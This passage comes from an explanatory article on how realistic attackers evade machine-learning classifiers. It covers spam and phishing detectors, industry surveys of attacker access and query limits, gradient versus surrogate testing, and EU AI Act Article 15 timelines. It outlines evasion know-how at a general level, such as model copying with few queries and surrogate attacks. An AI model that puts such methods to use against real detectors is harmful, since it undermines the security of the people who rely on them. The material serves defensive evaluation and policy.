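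The second case is Facebook's spam detection, which has four layers, each combining machine learning with other methods. A spammer has to get past all four. The upper layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. The system also delays its response, and the spammer may not know that a classifier caused it. Testing one classifier alone can therefore overestimate how often attacks on the complete system succeed.

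The third case is a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on adversarial machine learning. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the number of queries alone is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes, because it leaves out people's time. The contest also shows that attackers who know little about a detector can be dangerous without a surrogate.

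Researchers have paid little attention to such costs. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in money. They argue that a defence that works only against attackers with limited knowledge can still be worth having, because those attackers are more common.

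### How much access outsiders have

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, which gives a more direct estimate of what attackers can find out. They recruited participants between April and July 2023 through personal contacts, social media and professional groups, and asked each to describe one project.

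Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both obtain the model and submit inputs to it, as a white-box evasion attack requires. In 34.6% of cases, the conditions allowed a black-box attack. In 7.4%, outsiders could submit inputs but could not see the model's outputs or anything else. Such an attacker could still use a surrogate, but could not train it on the target's outputs.

The survey also asked how many queries an outsider could make.

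| Queries allowed | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 15.6% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

Most of the published black-box evasion attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared need between 100 and 1,000 queries. At least 24.1% of their participants' systems would have allowed 800, the number that Papernot and colleagues' first attacks on Amazon and Google needed. Grosse and colleagues point out that only 4.8% of participants reported a range of 100 to 1,000, but this figure understates the attacks' relevance because it leaves out systems that allow more queries.

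A low query limit doesn't protect every model either. In the survey, 27.2% of participants said that their data had 10 to 100 features. If a logistic regression with 50 features returns exact probabilities, an attacker can copy it with 51 queries. Of all participants, 48.1% said that they fine-tune models from third parties. An outsider who can identify the original model could build his surrogate from it, and shared pretraining made attacks on deepfake detectors considerably more successful.

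The survey measures the access that companies knowingly give to outsiders, not how often models leak or what employees could take with them, so 4.1% is not an estimate of q. Grosse and colleagues warn that the real threat may be greater than participants reported. They put the margin of error at about 6 percentage points. Most participants worked for companies based in Europe or North America.

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker, but they also found that the conditions for all six kinds of attack they studied, including evasion, exist in practice. They ask for more research on transfer between models trained on different data, and advise against relying on settings that are easy to change, such as the number of queries allowed. How much access a company gave was not significantly correlated with its staff's knowledge of security, so some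 of the secrecy that protects these models may be accidental and could end when the company changes its product.

### Replies and newer evidence

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) supports testing against realistic attackers. It reviews incidents that others had presented as real-world attacks, most from a list kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. It finds that some would not have achieved what a real attacker wants, and that some were carried out by academics without malice. It recommends cheaper ways to reduce the risk than making the model robust.

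*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to network intrusion detection. It argues that gradient-based attacks are impractical because real attackers don't have the detector's gradients and normally cannot query it, and because the features depend too much on one another. It considers the most practical attack to be blind changes to the traffic, which require no knowledge of the model. But an attacker without gradients or queries could still train a surrogate on true labels. The dependence between features is a better objection, because it limits what any attacker can change.

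*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) offers a reason to test with gradient attacks even if no criminal uses them. Its attack uses gradients to find promising changes to a file, then tries many of them and keeps the best. The paper assumes that an attacker who doesn't compute gradients could follow almost the same procedure with randomly chosen changes. If so, a gradient attack helps an evaluator quickly find weaknesses that others might find by trial and error. The Android experiments of McFadden and colleagues give this assumption some support, since random changes often evaded the detectors there.

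The evidence about real attackers challenges surrogate tests as much as tests with perfect knowledge, because both usually rely on gradients. A designer who wants to know what current attackers can do should add to the evaluation the tricks they already use, such as those found on the phishing pages.

The two sides disagree more about what to do with the results than about testing itself. Running an attack with perfect knowledge takes the designer little effort, since they already have the model. The costs that Apruzzese and colleagues object to come mainly from defending against such an attack. A designer can therefore always run the worst-case test and pay for hardening only where the likely damage justifies it. Hardening may not be justified for a spam filter that the company retrains every week, but even a small chance of a well-informed attacker may justify it for an identity check that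 guards valuable accounts.

### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers evasion, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as remote biometric identification. A spam filter is not high-risk merely because spammers attack it. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several kinds of attack, including "adversarial examples or model evasion".

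Article 15 sets no maximum evasion rate and doesn't specify what the simulated attacker should know. It requires solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", which is compatible with both sides of the dispute. Grosse and colleagues consider the words "where appropriate" crucial, because different systems are open to different attacks. Providers must declare their system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but the article doesn't explicitly require them to declare its accuracy under attack.

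These requirements do not apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometric identification. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are products covered by the EU laws in Annex I, or parts of such products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will generally be covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

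One reason for the new dates was a delay in preparing technical standards. The relevant standard for evasion is prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), a draft from CEN, a European standards organisation. It was open for public comment from 15 May to 14 July 2026 and still has to pass a formal vote. DIN, the German standards body, says the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves a given security goal. The published summary of the draft's scope includes model evasion but does not specify a test, a type of attacker or an acceptable evasion rate.

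The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (November 2026) called for more openness about how such standards are written. Until a standard specifies which attackers to simulate, a provider preparing for Article 15 has to choose them and be able to justify the choice.
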